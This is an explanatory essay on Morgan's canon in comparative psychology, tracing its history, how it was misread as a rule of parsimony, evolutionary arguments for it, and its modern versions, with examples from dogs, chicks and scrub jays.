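# Morgan's Canon and Whether Parsimony Favours Deflationary Explanations of Cognition

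## What does Morgan's canon say, and what was it meant to prevent?

Morgan's canon is a rule in comparative psychology, the study of animal minds and behaviour alongside our own. Under the rule, psychologists should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one is enough. For example, if a dog opens a gate and could have learned to do so by trial and error, a psychologist who follows the canon does not credit the dog with understanding latches. The rule is named after Conwy Lloyd Morgan (1852–1936), a British geologist and zoologist at Bristol whom textbooks often call the father of modern comparative psychology. He announced it in 1892, and the best-known wording is in his 1894 book *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*.

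People still argue about the canon because it seems to favour deflationary explanations, which credit a creature with less mental sophistication than its behaviour suggests. Most deflationary explanations of animal behaviour appeal to associative learning, which is learning by forming or strengthening links between stimuli, responses and outcomes. Their defenders often call them more parsimonious, meaning that they require fewer of something, such as entities or processes. They also tend to accuse their opponents of anthropomorphism, the habit of crediting non-human things with human-like mental traits. The main philosophical question about the canon is whether parsimony does favour deflationary explanations, and whether that would be any reason to believe them. Morgan's own answer differed from the one that most of his successors attributed to him.

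### Darwin, Romanes and the anecdotes

Darwin argued in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that if humans descended from other animals, minds as well as bodies should differ by degrees across the animal kingdom. His protégé George John Romanes, a physiologist, set out to document this. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich's *Building a science of animal minds* describes Romanes's *Animal Intelligence* (1882) as a compendium of reports on creatures from amoebae to great apes. Most are anecdotes of chance observations that Romanes had made himself, found in print or received from correspondents. He planned to use them in a second book to work out how mind had evolved.

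Romanes knew that anecdotes were risky. *Lloyd Morgan's Canon* (Thomas, 1998) points out that he had few experiments to draw on and that he set rules for which stories to accept. His mistake was to quote his informants in full, including their interpretations. One of them, a Mrs Hutton, saw ants bury other ants and reported that the ants had killed some of those they buried for shirking their share of the digging. Romanes wanted to use only the burial, which he attributed to an instinct for sanitation, but critics still ridiculed him for his informants' interpretations.

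Morgan had identified the difficulty in an 1886 article. In one of Romanes's stories, an orangutan untied three knots in a rope that was too short to reach a key while knotted. The witness added that the animal had recognised the obstacle. Morgan said that the untying was a fact, but the recognising was an inference that another witness might not have drawn.

Morgan's deeper worry was that people interpret an animal's behaviour by analogy with their own minds, and can't check the result by talking to the animal as they could with another person. In 1886 he concluded that a science of animal minds was out of reach, and that psychologists should study only habits and activities. Romanes had already objected in 1884, in answer to Morgan's earlier criticisms, that this line of argument would rule out human psychology too.

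By 1890 Morgan had largely come to agree with Romanes, and their remaining disagreement was about reason. Romanes tended to count any learning from individual experience as reason. He thought a dog that learned to allow for the current when swimming across a river had a conceptual grasp of the current and its effect on swimmers. Morgan thought the dog might only have learned that going in at one spot ends in mud, and that going in further upstream ends at a good landing place. The canon is a rule for choosing between explanations like these.

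### The dog at the gate

Morgan's best example was his own fox-terrier, Tony. When Tony wanted to go out, he put his head under the latch of the garden gate, lifted it and waited for the gate to swing open. Morgan had watched this habit form, but a visitor who hadn't might well have supposed that the dog saw what he wanted and knew how to get it.

The gate had vertical iron bars five or six inches apart, with similar rails along a low wall on either side. At first Tony ran up and down the wall, pushing his head out between the bars at different places and looking into the road for three or four minutes. He paid the gate no special attention, though he had gone out through it many times and could have seen Morgan lift the latch. Then he happened to put his head out under the latch and lifted it. He pulled back and began looking out somewhere else, then noticed the gate swinging and bolted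 through. After that, Morgan let him open the gate himself. Tony gradually put his head in fewer wrong places, but he took nearly three weeks and about a dozen outings to go straight to the right one.

Tony might have reasoned, forming a general idea of lifting the latch as a means of getting out and then applying it. Or he might have learned by trial and error, stumbling on a movement that opened the gate, with each success strengthening the link between that spot and the road. Morgan thought trial and error explained everything he had seen, and that Tony never had any idea why looking out at that spot should lead to a walk.

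The canon matters less in this example than one might expect. Someone who had seen only the finished trick would need it to choose between the two explanations, since both would fit. But the three weeks of fumbling are evidence against understanding, because a dog that grasped what a latch does should not need a dozen outings to find it again. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich take Morgan's main lesson to be that we settle such questions by learning the whole history of a behaviour. Even that history isn't quite conclusive, since a dog could fumble for three weeks and understand the latch in the fourth.

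Another set of trials with Tony comes closer to testing what he understood. Morgan threw a ball into a right-angled corner so that it bounced off to the left. By the fourth day, the dog reliably took a short cut to meet it. On the fifth day, Morgan bounced the ball off the other wall. Tony raced to the left as usual and searched for eleven minutes without finding it. He later learned to cut to the right, and was confused again when the ball went left. He never learned to tell from the direction of the throw which way the ball would bounce. An animal that had associated a place with the ball would behave like this, but it is hard to see why one that understood rebounds would.

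Morgan had also watched dogs struggle to bring a stick through vertical railings, but two correspondents wrote to him about dogs that managed it without bungling first. He reported the letters in his preface and said that occasional observations like these did not overturn systematic ones. That is a fair point, but immediate success is what a defender of animal reason would hope to find. Morgan urged anyone who saw such behaviour to observe it further.

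### Instinct, intelligence and reason

The scale in Morgan's rule runs from instinct through intelligence to reason. Instinct covers coordinated behaviour that members of a species perform with little or no learning. Morgan used "intelligence" more narrowly than we do, to mean roughly associative learning, in which an animal profits from its own experience by associating one thing with another. An animal reasons only if it can pick out a relation, such as that between means and end, and think about it apart from the particular things related.

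Morgan also cared about the lower boundary, between instinct and intelligence. Douglas Spalding's experiments had convinced him that newly hatched chicks peck accurately by pure instinct. Then a correspondent, T. Mann Jones, sent him contrary observations, so Morgan raised some chicks in an incubator in his study to check. They pecked at once but not skilfully, and they had to taste nasty caterpillars before they learned to leave them alone. So he moved his explanation up the scale, from instinct to intelligence. The experiments had led him to attribute more mind to the animal than he had before, which is important given what later psychologists made of the canon.

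The upper boundary drew the sharpest criticism. L. T. Hobhouse, who had run animal experiments himself, thought it arbitrary. A horse learns to lift a latch. A man can explain to a child how the latch works, but a physicist might say that the man doesn't understand it unless he sees the principle of the lever, and a metaphysician could find fault with the physicist. Hobhouse asked why "reason" should begin with the man if each of them merely takes the analysis further than the last. Morgan answered that the horse shows no analysis at all, so the question of degree doesn't arise. He cited Hobhouse's own dog Jack, which learned to push back a bolt without grasping that the point was to clear the staple.

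Hobhouse made a stronger objection in the case of the rabbit. A dog used to chase a rabbit nearly every morning along a curved shrubbery, and each time lost it down a drain at the far end. One day the dog ran straight to the drain and caught the rabbit when it arrived. The writer who reported this credited the dog with concluding that the chord of a circle is shorter than its arc. Morgan thought the sight of the rabbit had simply called up the idea of the drain. Hobhouse objected that the idea of the drain wasn't enough, because the dog wanted the rabbit. It had to expect the rabbit to reach the drain shortly, and Hobhouse considered that expectation a judgement.

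Morgan replied that expectations of this sort were what he had meant by intelligence all along. The reply preserves his classification, but it also shows that intelligence, his lower process, is a good deal richer than a chain of reflexes. It includes expectation, and he had earlier added the power to choose between conflicting promptings.

Morgan also never properly set out the steps of the scale. Thomas (2019), in *Morgan's Canon*, has to piece them together from chapter titles, which move from association to the perception of relations and then to conceptual thought and reason. Romanes had drawn up a chart with numbered steps of intellectual development, on which molluscs reached one kind of association and monkeys and elephants reached the use of tools. Morgan doubted that anyone could produce such a chart that another independent observer would fully accept. That doubt applies to his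 own scale too, and the canon is unclear wherever it is unclear which of two explanations ranks higher.

### The wording, from 1892 to 1903

Morgan first announced the canon in August 1892, as Radick (2000) recounts in *Morgan's canon, Garner's phonograph, and the evolutionary origins of language and reason*. The sentence most people quote is on page 53 of his 1894 book, where he wrote that we may not "interpret an action as the outcome of the exercise of a higher psychical faculty" if we can attribute it to one "which stands lower in the psychological scale".

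The second edition, of 1903, keeps that sentence and adds a new version six pages later, because Morgan had come to think the word "faculty" unfortunate for suggesting a mind made of separate departments. Under the new wording, we should not interpret an animal's activity "in terms of higher psychological processes" if we can fairly interpret it by processes lower in "the scale of psychological evolution and development". The qualification "fairly" had already appeared in 1892, and is missing only from the famous sentence on page 53.

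Morgan followed the new version with a clause that many readers have overlooked. It says the canon "by no means excludes" an explanation by higher processes if we already have independent evidence that they occur in the animal. Thomas quotes a 1981 history of the field by B. Singer that traces the clause to Morgan's *Animal Behaviour* of 1900, a little before the second edition. According to Singer, Morgan had to add it because some researchers refused to accept higher processes even where the evidence suggested them.

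### What the rule leaves open

The canon is about which kinds of mental activity an animal is capable of, and only indirectly about what lay behind one particular act. This comes out in Morgan's answer to the complaint that his rule is ungenerous. We think poorly of people who always see the lowest motive in what a neighbour does, so why treat a dog that way? Because with the neighbour, Morgan said, we already know that higher and lower motives are both possible. If we knew as much about the dog, the scientific problem would be solved, and it would matter little which process had produced this or that act. (He added that an ungenerous view of a neighbour can do him grave social wrong, while an ungenerous view of animals has no comparable practical consequences. Anyone who thinks that our treatment of animals depends on what we believe about their minds will want to dispute that.)

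Under the clause on independent evidence, the restriction holds only while nobody has shown that the animal has the higher process. Suppose Tony had shown in other tasks that he could pick out relations and reason about them. A psychologist could then explain his behaviour at the gate by reason, even though association would explain it too.

Morgan's lower processes are also mental. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich report that by 1890 he thought intelligent action always involved consciousness and instinctive action might. He also insisted that every explanation of an animal's mind must start from introspection. To illustrate this, he imagined a chronometer that could reason and that studied other timepieces. It could explain them only by analogy with its own works, so it would tend to assume that every clock runs on a mainspring, though some run on falling weights. Morgan therefore accepted some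 anthropomorphism as part of his method, but asked that it be used carefully.

Morgan explained the behaviour of some creatures without appealing to a mind at all. In *Animal Behaviour* (1900), he discussed H. S. Jennings's experiments on *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal that lives in stagnant water. Paramecia gather, as if by choice, around the clots of bacteria they feed on. They gather in the same way around blotting paper or sponge, because contact with almost any such substance slows the beating of the tiny hairs that propel them. Morgan did not have to assume this explanation, because Jennings had shown it by experiment.

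Morgan conceded that it may often seem simpler to explain a clever action by reason, since a single flash of understanding replaces a long and messy history of learning. But he held that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". Direct creation is a simpler account of living things than evolution, and a sudden rift in the earth's crust is a simpler account of the Colorado canyon than ages of wear by the river, yet science accepts neither of the simpler accounts. Morgan also observed that the explanation by reason looks simple only because it assumes a complicated mind in the animal. His complaint was that nobody had good inductive grounds for this assumption, not that the lower explanation was simpler after all. His positive case for the canon rested on evolution.

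### How the rule became a ban

Historians disagree about what Morgan was trying to prevent. Some see the canon as a guard against Romanes's anthropomorphism. In *How Lloyd Morgan's Canon Backfired* (1993), the psychologist Alan Costall took nearly the opposite view, that Morgan accepted Romanes's point that we can study animal minds only by analogy with our own, and wanted to make this method more rigorous. Radick traces the canon to the philologist Max Müller's doctrine that there is no reason without language, which would explain why Morgan expected animals to lack reason. In 1893, however, Morgan called this expectation an opinion rather than a settled conviction, and said he would not be ashamed to change his mind before the year was out.

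Morgan's own text fits Costall's reading best. In it, Morgan criticises people who think they need only watch an animal carefully and explain what it does "in the most natural manner". They mean the way they would explain a neighbour's behaviour, and they don't notice that they are drawing an inference. The error he had in mind was seeing a polished performance and immediately concluding that it was the product of reason.

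Within a few decades psychologists were using the canon for a new purpose, to support behaviourism. This movement confined psychology to observable behaviour and dominated the field in America for much of the first half of the twentieth century. Behaviourists could point to earlier experiments by Edward Thorndike, who in 1898 shut hungry cats in small cages and timed how long they took to claw the loop or button that opened the door. The cats improved gradually, and Thorndike concluded that pleasure had reinforced the successful movement. Many historians think Morgan's work directly inspired these experiments, but Morgan criticised them. He said that a starving kitten in a cramped box, with the bolt hidden from view, has little opportunity to understand anything, so its failure to do so is weak evidence that cats cannot reason.

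The misreading of the canon began before behaviourism. Thomas found an author equating the canon with the law of parsimony as early as 1896, and in 1908 Margaret Washburn paraphrased it as advice to take the simpler interpretation when in doubt. E. G. Boring's standard history of psychology repeated the equation in 1929. If "lower" means "simpler", readers can easily conclude that the simplest explanation involves no mind at all, and so treat a rule for choosing between two kinds of mental process as a reason to reject both. In 1939 a psychologist named Waters wrote that the canon's immediate effect had been to outlaw any description of animal behaviour as due to mental processes. That was plainly not Morgan's purpose, since he spent most of his book describing such processes. According to Costall, later commentators took the canon for an outright prohibition on treating animals as anything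 but mechanical automata.

The reading of the canon as a rule of parsimony has lasted. Thomas found that 18 of 32 history of psychology textbooks published between 1991 and 2005 present it that way. In *Morgan's Canon*, the philosopher Steward (2018) argues that wide acceptance of the canon has led psychologists to interpret animal behaviour too mechanistically. Morgan lived until 1936, well into the behaviourist period, but it is not clear that he did much to correct his readers apart from the clause on independent evidence. His autobiography mentions the canon only in passing.

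## Did Morgan have a good argument for preferring the lower process?

Morgan didn't think lower explanations were simpler, so he needed another reason to prefer them. He held that we can understand an animal's mind only by analogy with ours, which invites the objection that we should apply the analogy in full. People open gates because they understand latches, so perhaps dogs do too. Morgan conceded that this objection might be valid if we ignored evolution. But minds have evolved along diverging lines, as bodies have, and any given animal may be at a stage where a higher faculty has not yet developed out of the lower ones. He concluded that we should not assume an animal has the faculty until someone has shown good reason to think it does.

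### Three pictures of an animal mind

Morgan illustrated the argument with a diagram of a human mind beside the minds of two animals. He gave the human mind three faculties, stacked from lowest to highest, and described three ways an animal might differ from it.

Under what Morgan called the method of levels, animals differ only in how far up the hierarchy of faculties they have reached. A dog has all of our lowest faculty, a good part of the middle one and none of the highest. Under the method of uniform reduction, the dog has all three faculties in the same proportions as we do, but less of each. Under the method of variation, each faculty can be larger or smaller than ours independently of the others, so the dog might surpass us in the lowest and fall short by different amounts in the other two. The numbers below are invented, with each human faculty set at 10.

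| | Lowest faculty | Middle faculty | Highest faculty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Dog, by levels | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Dog, by uniform reduction | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Dog, by variation | 13 | 7 | 3 |

Morgan favoured variation. Species live under different conditions, and he expected natural selection to develop the faculties useful to each way of life. He also thought observation supported this, though he gave no examples at this point. He called variation the least anthropomorphic of the three methods and therefore the most difficult. With the other two, we can work out the dog's mind from our own by taking something away or scaling everything down, but variation provides no such formula.

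Some evolutionists would have objected to any picture in which some animals entirely lack a higher faculty, because they held that whatever appears in higher animals must already exist in rudimentary form in lower ones. Morgan replied that this follows only if higher faculties cannot evolve from lower ones. Anyone who believes they can't must either credit every animal from the amoeba upwards with all the human faculties in some reduced form or say that the higher faculties arose by some means other than natural evolution, and Morgan accepted neither view.

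This is a good reply, but it shows only that an animal could have none of the highest faculty. Variation doesn't favour low estimates of animal minds in general. In Morgan's own example, the dog has some of the highest faculty, and only the other animal in his diagram has none. If minds vary, we shouldn't assume that a dog's mind is like ours, but it doesn't follow that the dog's mind falls short of ours in the particular way the canon suggests.

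### What the argument leaves out

We shouldn't assume that an animal has reason when it may lack it. Morgan's canon goes further and requires us to explain its behaviour by the lower process. But the animal may also have reached the stage where reason has evolved. If all we know is that it could be at that stage or an earlier one, the natural conclusion is that we don't know which process is at work.

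The philosopher Elliott Sober criticised Morgan's justification in his 1998 chapter "Morgan's Canon". As Radick describes it, Sober draws on modern evolutionary biology and probabilistic inference, and also tries to put the canon on firmer foundations. The probabilistic problem is that we can't infer from the order in which two faculties evolved which is more likely to have caused a particular behaviour. Suppose someone takes the same route to work every day. She may do it out of habit, or because she has compared the alternatives and found this one quickest. The capacity for habit evolved long before the ability to compare routes, but we can't use that to decide which explains her choice.

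Morgan could answer that he was asking what an animal is capable of, and only indirectly what caused one act. But knowing that reason evolved after association still doesn't tell us whether a particular species has evolved reason.

A more promising repair is to say that the lower process is already known to exist in the animal, while the higher one is only a supposition. Thomas reads Morgan in roughly this way. The argument has some merit in the case of association. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that associative learning appears in nearly all vertebrates and in some invertebrates, such as honeybees and cuttlefish. A psychologist who explains a dog's behaviour by association therefore appeals to a process that dogs certainly have. But if dogs also have reason, association may still not explain the behaviour, so Morgan needs some grounds for thinking that the higher faculty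 is absent.

### Clatterbuck and Sober's two premises

Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, find such grounds in Morgan's own assumptions. They say that philosophers have generally considered his argument fatally flawed, and they disagree. (This is the same Sober who criticised Morgan's justification in 1998.) In their account the argument has two premises:

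1. An organism that has a higher mental faculty must also have a lower one.
2. A new mental faculty evolves only if it provides a new adaptive advantage.

To see how these premises support the canon, suppose association is enough to explain everything useful that an animal does. If the animal could also reason, by the first premise it would have both faculties. Assuming association came first, reason would have had to evolve in creatures that already managed without it, and it would have given them nothing new. By the second premise, it would not have evolved. So the animal probably can't reason.

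This is a better argument than the one about stages, because it gives a reason to think that the higher faculty is missing. It also makes sense of the clause Morgan added to the canon about independent evidence. Once an animal has done something that only reason could explain, reason has been useful to it, and the argument no longer counts against the animal having that faculty.

But the argument only works when applied to all of an animal's behaviour together. If association can explain how a dog opens a gate, that is weak evidence that dogs don't reason, since reason might have evolved because it helped them hunt or deal with other dogs. Many people who invoke the canon are trying to explain a single behaviour, and the premises then give them little reason to prefer the lower process.

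The first premise fits what Morgan says elsewhere. He wrote that higher faculties evolve from "lower precursors", and in *Animal Life and Intelligence* (1890–1), as Radick quotes him, he described analytic thought as "grafted" on to perception. The premise is also plausible for association and reason, given how widespread association is. It is less plausible as a general law, because species lose traits as well as gain them, and under Morgan's own method of variation any faculty can shrink, including a low one. This doesn't defeat the argument, which mainly requires the lower faculty to have been present when the higher one would have evolved. But if the animal has since lost the lower faculty, that faculty can't explain its behaviour now.

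The first premise also gives less support on its own for preferring the lower process than one might think. In a made-up example, 90% of the species in a group can learn by association, 60% can reason, and all the reasoners can also learn by association. Association is more common, but only 30% of the species have it without reason, so a species picked at random is twice as likely to reason as to have association alone. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise.

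The second premise is a form of adaptationism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "empirical" adaptationism as the view that natural selection is ubiquitous, free from constraints and sufficient to explain the evolution of most traits. The premise about faculties is more modest in one respect, since it concerns only minds and doesn't require them to be the best possible. But it is stricter in another, because it allows no exceptions. There are at least three ways in which it could let the argument down:

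- A faculty might come along with something else that selection favoured. Morgan followed Max Müller in thinking that reason and language developed together. If they did, selection for better communication could have brought reason with it, whether or not reasoning was any use at first.
- A faculty might outlast its usefulness. The premise is about what it takes for a faculty to evolve, and a species could inherit reason from ancestors who needed it more.
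- The advantage might lie in doing the same thing faster or more reliably. A dog that understood latches could have been through Morgan's gate on the first day, well ahead of Tony. Anyone who looked only at the finished trick would see no advantage in understanding.

None of these refutes the argument. The last is a warning about how to apply it, because we can observe how fast an animal learns, as Morgan did with Tony. The other two mean that the second premise is at best a good generalisation. I expect a complicated faculty to spread through a species for some reason, but that reason may not be evident in the animal's present behaviour.

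Whether this was Morgan's argument is also debatable. The historians Boakes and Richards had already attributed a similar one to him, that natural selection will never favour more complex mental processes where simpler ones are enough. Radick calls that argument interesting but denies that it is Morgan's. He reads Morgan as relying on evolution's power to shape animal minds without constraint, whereas Boakes and Richards's version relies on the limits of that power.

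The text doesn't settle the matter. Morgan wrote that faculties which could give "decisive advantage in the struggle for existence" would develop "in strict accordance" with the conditions of life. This implies that useful faculties will evolve, but the second premise is that useless ones won't. We can derive that premise if we take the word "strict" literally, since a mind strictly fitted to its circumstances would have nothing surplus. I think this is a fair reconstruction of what Morgan may have assumed, but he doesn't spell it out where he defends the canon.

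Clatterbuck and Sober mainly want to show where Morgan's argument for the canon fits in his larger framework. They say that defending the argument or the canon is not their main aim, and they don't claim that the argument succeeds. So one can accept their account of Morgan and still reject the canon, for instance by doubting that faculties evolve only when they bring an advantage.

### Looking for the extra behaviour

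If a higher faculty has to bring some advantage, an animal that has it should be able to do something that animals without it can't. Psychologists can look for that extra behaviour. How much they learn from not finding it depends on likelihoods. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of what we observe if the hypothesis is true.

Tony is now equally likely to open the gate whether he understands the latch or has only learned where to put his head. The ratio of the likelihoods is 1, so watching him open it favours neither hypothesis. Now suppose that Morgan had replaced the latch with one that has to be pressed down. For illustration, say Tony would have a 0.8 probability of promptly working out the new latch if he understood latches, and a 0.1 probability of hitting on the answer by luck if he had only learned where to put his head.

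If the higher hypothesis is true and he understands, the probability that he fails is 0.2. If the lower hypothesis is true, it is 0.9. Failure therefore favours the lower hypothesis by 0.9 to 0.2, or 4.5 to 1, while success favours the higher one by 0.8 to 0.1, or 8 to 1. The same test can support either explanation, so the reasoning is not biased towards the lower one.

Failure on a poor test is weak evidence for the lower hypothesis. Suppose that even a dog that understood latches would manage the new one only 30% of the time, perhaps because it was frightened or couldn't see the mechanism. Failure would then favour the lower hypothesis by only 0.9 to 0.7, or about 1.3 to 1. Morgan in effect made this complaint about Thorndike's experiments with starving kittens. But two independent failures on good tests, each favouring the lower hypothesis by 4.5 to 1, together favour it by about 20 to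 1.

These ratios measure how far the evidence should change our beliefs, but our conclusion also depends on how probable we thought each explanation beforehand. If someone first thought understanding three times as probable as mere habit, one failure favouring habit by 4.5 to 1 would lead them to think habit 1.5 times as probable as understanding.

The second premise affects the figure of 0.8. If faculties evolve only when they are useful, a dog that can reason must be able to do something with its reason, and a well-chosen test has a good chance of revealing it. If faculties can also be by-products with no use, the figure should be lower, and failing the test is weaker evidence against reason. In either case, if nobody has looked for the extra behaviour, its absence from the record is no evidence against the higher faculty, and the ratio stays at 1.

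The canon matters most when the observations fit both explanations equally well, because it still requires us to choose the lower one. Likelihoods can't justify that choice, so it would need support from what we believed beforehand. Morgan's argument provides such support only if we know enough about the animal's way of life to say that it would gain nothing from reasoning. We rarely know that about a species whose behaviour we have only begun to study. In such a case, I think the argument supports suspending judgement, which is a weaker conclusion than preferring the lower explanation.

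### Why Morgan wanted the canon

Historians disagree about whether evolution was Morgan's real reason. Radick thinks it replaced an earlier one. In 1882 Morgan had written to *Nature* that animals could not form abstract ideas, because abstraction arises from using words. We see a plum, call it round and blue, make the nouns "roundness" and "blueness" from these words, and come to think of the qualities as things in their own right. Morgan thought a dog could expect a biscuit to taste good but, without words, couldn't consider "good for eating" apart from the biscuit. If Morgan and Müller were right, a rule against crediting animals with reason would seldom lead to mistakes.

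Then an American naturalist, Richard Lynch Garner, tried to show that animals did have language. In 1891 he began to record monkeys on an Edison phonograph and play the sounds back to other monkeys. He claimed to have translated Capuchin words for food, drink and alarm. He agreed with Müller that language and reason go together, and inferred that monkeys reason. In September 1892, about a month after Morgan first announced the canon, Garner sailed for the Congo to study gorillas and chimpanzees. Radick argues that the prospect of Garner returning with recordings of ape speech explains why Morgan said in 1893 that he might soon change his mind about animal reason. It would also explain why Morgan appealed to evolution and left out language when he defended the canon in 1894.

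The timing fits, and Morgan knew about Garner, since he reviewed Garner's book in *Nature*. But the review makes it hard to believe that Morgan was very worried. He found the monkeys' words no more impressive than the five sounds his own chicks made in their first week, though he thought Garner was right to experiment and wished him well. In the end Garner couldn't get a phonograph to take to Africa, and a London weekly accused him of spending his time there at a Catholic mission instead of among the apes.

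Evan Arnet looks instead to Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who based his psychology on evolution. Arnet argues that the canon works as Morgan intended only if mental evolution is a progressive, linear sequence, as Spencer believed. This is compatible with the method of variation, on which minds diverge, if the faculties always appear in the same order and species differ in how much of each they develop. Morgan therefore needed both the fixed order and the divergence. If reason could evolve by different routes in different lineages, without association as its foundation, Clatterbuck and Sober's first premise would fail.

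Fitzpatrick and Goodrich, who connect the canon with Morgan's turn to experiment, point out that he had already stated a version of the rule in *Animal Life and Intelligence*. He proposed there to assume that an animal's inferences are perceptual, meaning that they involve no abstract thought, unless well-observed facts require us to credit it with reason. He had adopted the preference, then, a few years before he published the evolutionary argument for it. This suggests that something other than evolution first convinced him, though the evolutionary argument could still be a good one.

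In Fitzpatrick and Goodrich's account, Morgan moved over the next few years from sorting through other people's anecdotes to studying experimentally how behaviour develops. They think we can understand the canon properly only as part of that programme. This makes his preference for the lower process easier to defend. A researcher who plans to keep testing an animal can take association as a working hypothesis without believing that the animal has no higher process, and can give it up when the animal does something association doesn't explain.

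## What do researchers take the canon to require today?

Psychologists still cite Morgan's canon, but they don't all mean the same rule by it. In *Against Morgan's Canon*, the philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick finds four versions in the modern literature. People use all four to discourage hasty claims about animal intelligence. The versions differ most over what to believe when the evidence fits a higher and a lower explanation equally well, which is when researchers tend to invoke the canon.

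### Four versions of the rule

The prohibitive canon bans explaining animal behaviour by thoughts, emotions, desires or any other internal mental states. Many behaviourists understood Morgan this way. Fitzpatrick quotes a 1943 textbook by C. R. Griffith, which told experimenters to look to the animal's situation, its behaviour and the machinery behind that behaviour, with no obligation to appeal further "to a mind, or to any other kind of mental factor". Few psychologists would now go so far, but Clive Wynne still defends a position he calls anti-mentalism, though he is careful not to attribute it to Morgan.

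Under the conservative canon, researchers accept the least sophisticated explanation that fits the data. Sophistication is a matter of degree: a reflex is less sophisticated than reasoning about means and ends, which is less sophisticated than metacognition, the capacity to reason about one's own mental states. In 2009, Crystal and Foote applied the canon to experiments on metacognition. They wrote that "it would be inappropriate" to explain the results by metacognition if associative learning or habit might account for them. Wasserman and Zentall wrote more bluntly in 2006 that, without clear evidence that an animal has used a more complex process, the canon "obliges us to assume that it has not".

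Under the weaker, restraining canon, researchers don't accept a higher explanation while a lower one is available, but they needn't accept the lower one either. Fitzpatrick finds this version in Dwyer and Burgess, who wrote in 2011 that psychologists should accept accounts that invoke higher-order mental functions only when "explanations in terms of simpler mechanisms are unavailable". In their introduction to animal behaviour (1998), Manning and Dawkins similarly warned readers not to credit honeybees with higher capacities "before eliminating every other possibility".

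The cautionary canon is only a reminder, mainly for students, that earlier researchers were sometimes too quick to see sophisticated thinking in animals. Fitzpatrick says he has never seen anyone state this version explicitly. Abramson (2023) comes close in *Research Methods in Comparative Psychology*, where he tells social science students that the canon provides a still-relevant "cautionary tale". But people who teach the canon may also mix the versions. *Why the study of comparative psychology is important to neuroscientists* warns readers to be careful about anthropomorphism, but also flatly tells them not to assume higher processing if lower processing can account for the data.

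According to Fitzpatrick, Morgan himself sometimes used the canon to defend a lower explanation and sometimes only as a reason not to accept a higher one. Defenders of the conservative and restraining versions can therefore both quote him.

### A jay that moves its food

Scrub jays hide food and come back for it later. If another jay is present, they either avoid hiding food or hide it and later move it in private. Voudouris, Cheke and Halina describe three explanations in *The Future Is Computational Comparative Cognition*. The first is mindreading (attributing mental states to others), in which the jay reasons that the onlooker will remember where the food is and intend to steal it. The second is that the jay has learned to associate the presence of other jays with losing food. The third is that onlookers stress the jay, and stress makes it hide and re-hide food more often.

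Elske van der Vaart and colleagues proposed the stress explanation in 2012 and built a simulated bird that worked this way. Its behaviour matched that of real birds in the laboratory. This shows that stress could produce the behaviour, but not that it does. If a researcher has no evidence favouring one of the three explanations over the others, her conclusion depends on which version of the canon she follows.

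| Version | Mindreading | Association or stress |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitive | Reject it, whatever later experiments find | Accept one of them, provided that "stress" means a bodily state and not an emotion |
| Conservative | Conclude for now that the jay isn't doing it | Accept whichever is lower |
| Restraining | Don't accept it, but don't deny it | Free to leave the question open |
| Cautionary | Be careful | No instruction |

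If she follows the conservative canon, she must also decide whether association or stress is lower. On Morgan's scale stress would presumably rank lower, because the response needn't involve any learning. But suppose she initially gave association a probability of 40%, and mindreading and stress 30% each. If the jay's behaviour is equally likely under all three explanations, seeing it leaves those figures unchanged. She would then be accepting stress even though she thinks it is probably false. Under the restraining canon, she can say that she doesn't know which explanation is right.

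### From "not shown" to "absent"

A researcher can find the evidence for mindreading in jays unconvincing and still have no opinion about whether jays read minds. To conclude that they don't, she needs something more, such as a good test that a mindreading jay would probably pass and that real jays fail, or background knowledge that makes mindreading unlikely in jays. *Position* (2026), a paper on studying humans, animals and machines through their behaviour, reports that the ethologist Frans de Waal warned against confusing a lack of evidence with evidence of absence.

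If nobody has reported a capacity in some species, an outsider may not be able to tell whether experimenters tested for it and found nothing or never tested for it. In *The hidden side of animal cognition research*, Farrar, Ostojić and Clayton (2021) asked researchers why some of their studies had gone unpublished, and the researchers often cited negative or inconclusive results.

Even good evidence that a jay isn't mindreading when it moves its food wouldn't show that it can't mindread. Concluding that an animal didn't use a process because nobody has shown that it did is therefore one inference, and concluding that the animal lacks the process because it didn't use it is another.

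In a 2008 article on metacognition, the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that first-order processes, which don't involve thinking about one's own thoughts, can explain the experimental results that others offer as evidence of metacognition in animals. He then invokes Morgan's canon to conclude that we should for now "refuse to attribute meta-cognitive processes to animals". Fitzpatrick reads Carruthers as inferring, at least provisionally, that animals lack metacognition, though the quoted words alone would also fit someone who was merely withholding belief. Fitzpatrick calls this inference "armchair denialism", because it treats the mere possibility of a lower explanation as enough reason to accept that explanation.

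Carruthers also argues that metacognition is probably rare in nature, because it is very demanding and requires first-order reasoning to be in place already. This is the right kind of argument for denial, since it gives a reason to expect that an animal lacks metacognition before anyone runs an experiment. Fitzpatrick replies that research on metacognition is at too early a stage for anyone to know how rare it is, and that it could be common if it brings some particular advantage. He also thinks the argument loses its force for primates closely related to humans, though he agrees that metacognition is probably too much for the tiny brain of a fruit fly. Evidence about brains, ways of life and close relatives can help to settle disagreements like these, but the canon can't, because it applies in the same way to a chimpanzee and a fly.

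The difference between withholding belief and denying can also affect what people study. Karl von Frisch worked for decades to establish that honeybees communicate the location and quality of food through their dances. Throughout that time, he could have accepted a lower explanation, that bees simply follow the scent of returning foragers. Fitzpatrick suspects that the dance language might have remained undiscovered if von Frisch had accepted the lowest explanation at the start. This is a guess, and people can provisionally accept an explanation while working hard to overturn it, but few would work for decades on a question they considered closed.

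Withholding belief can come close to denial if the standard for ending it is too high. Taken literally, Manning and Dawkins's advice to eliminate every other possibility sets a standard that no experiment can meet, because a determined critic can nearly always devise another lower explanation. Fitzpatrick says that scientists can usually hope only to make the rival explanations implausible. He accuses Povinelli and Vonk of demanding, in their 2003 article on chimpanzees, data that nobody could possibly interpret in any other way. A researcher with that standard could never conclude that chimpanzees have a higher capacity, even if she never denied that they have one. Fitzpatrick would replace the canon with evidentialism, under which researchers endorse no explanation, higher or lower, unless the evidence favours it over its rivals.

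### What researchers say they believe

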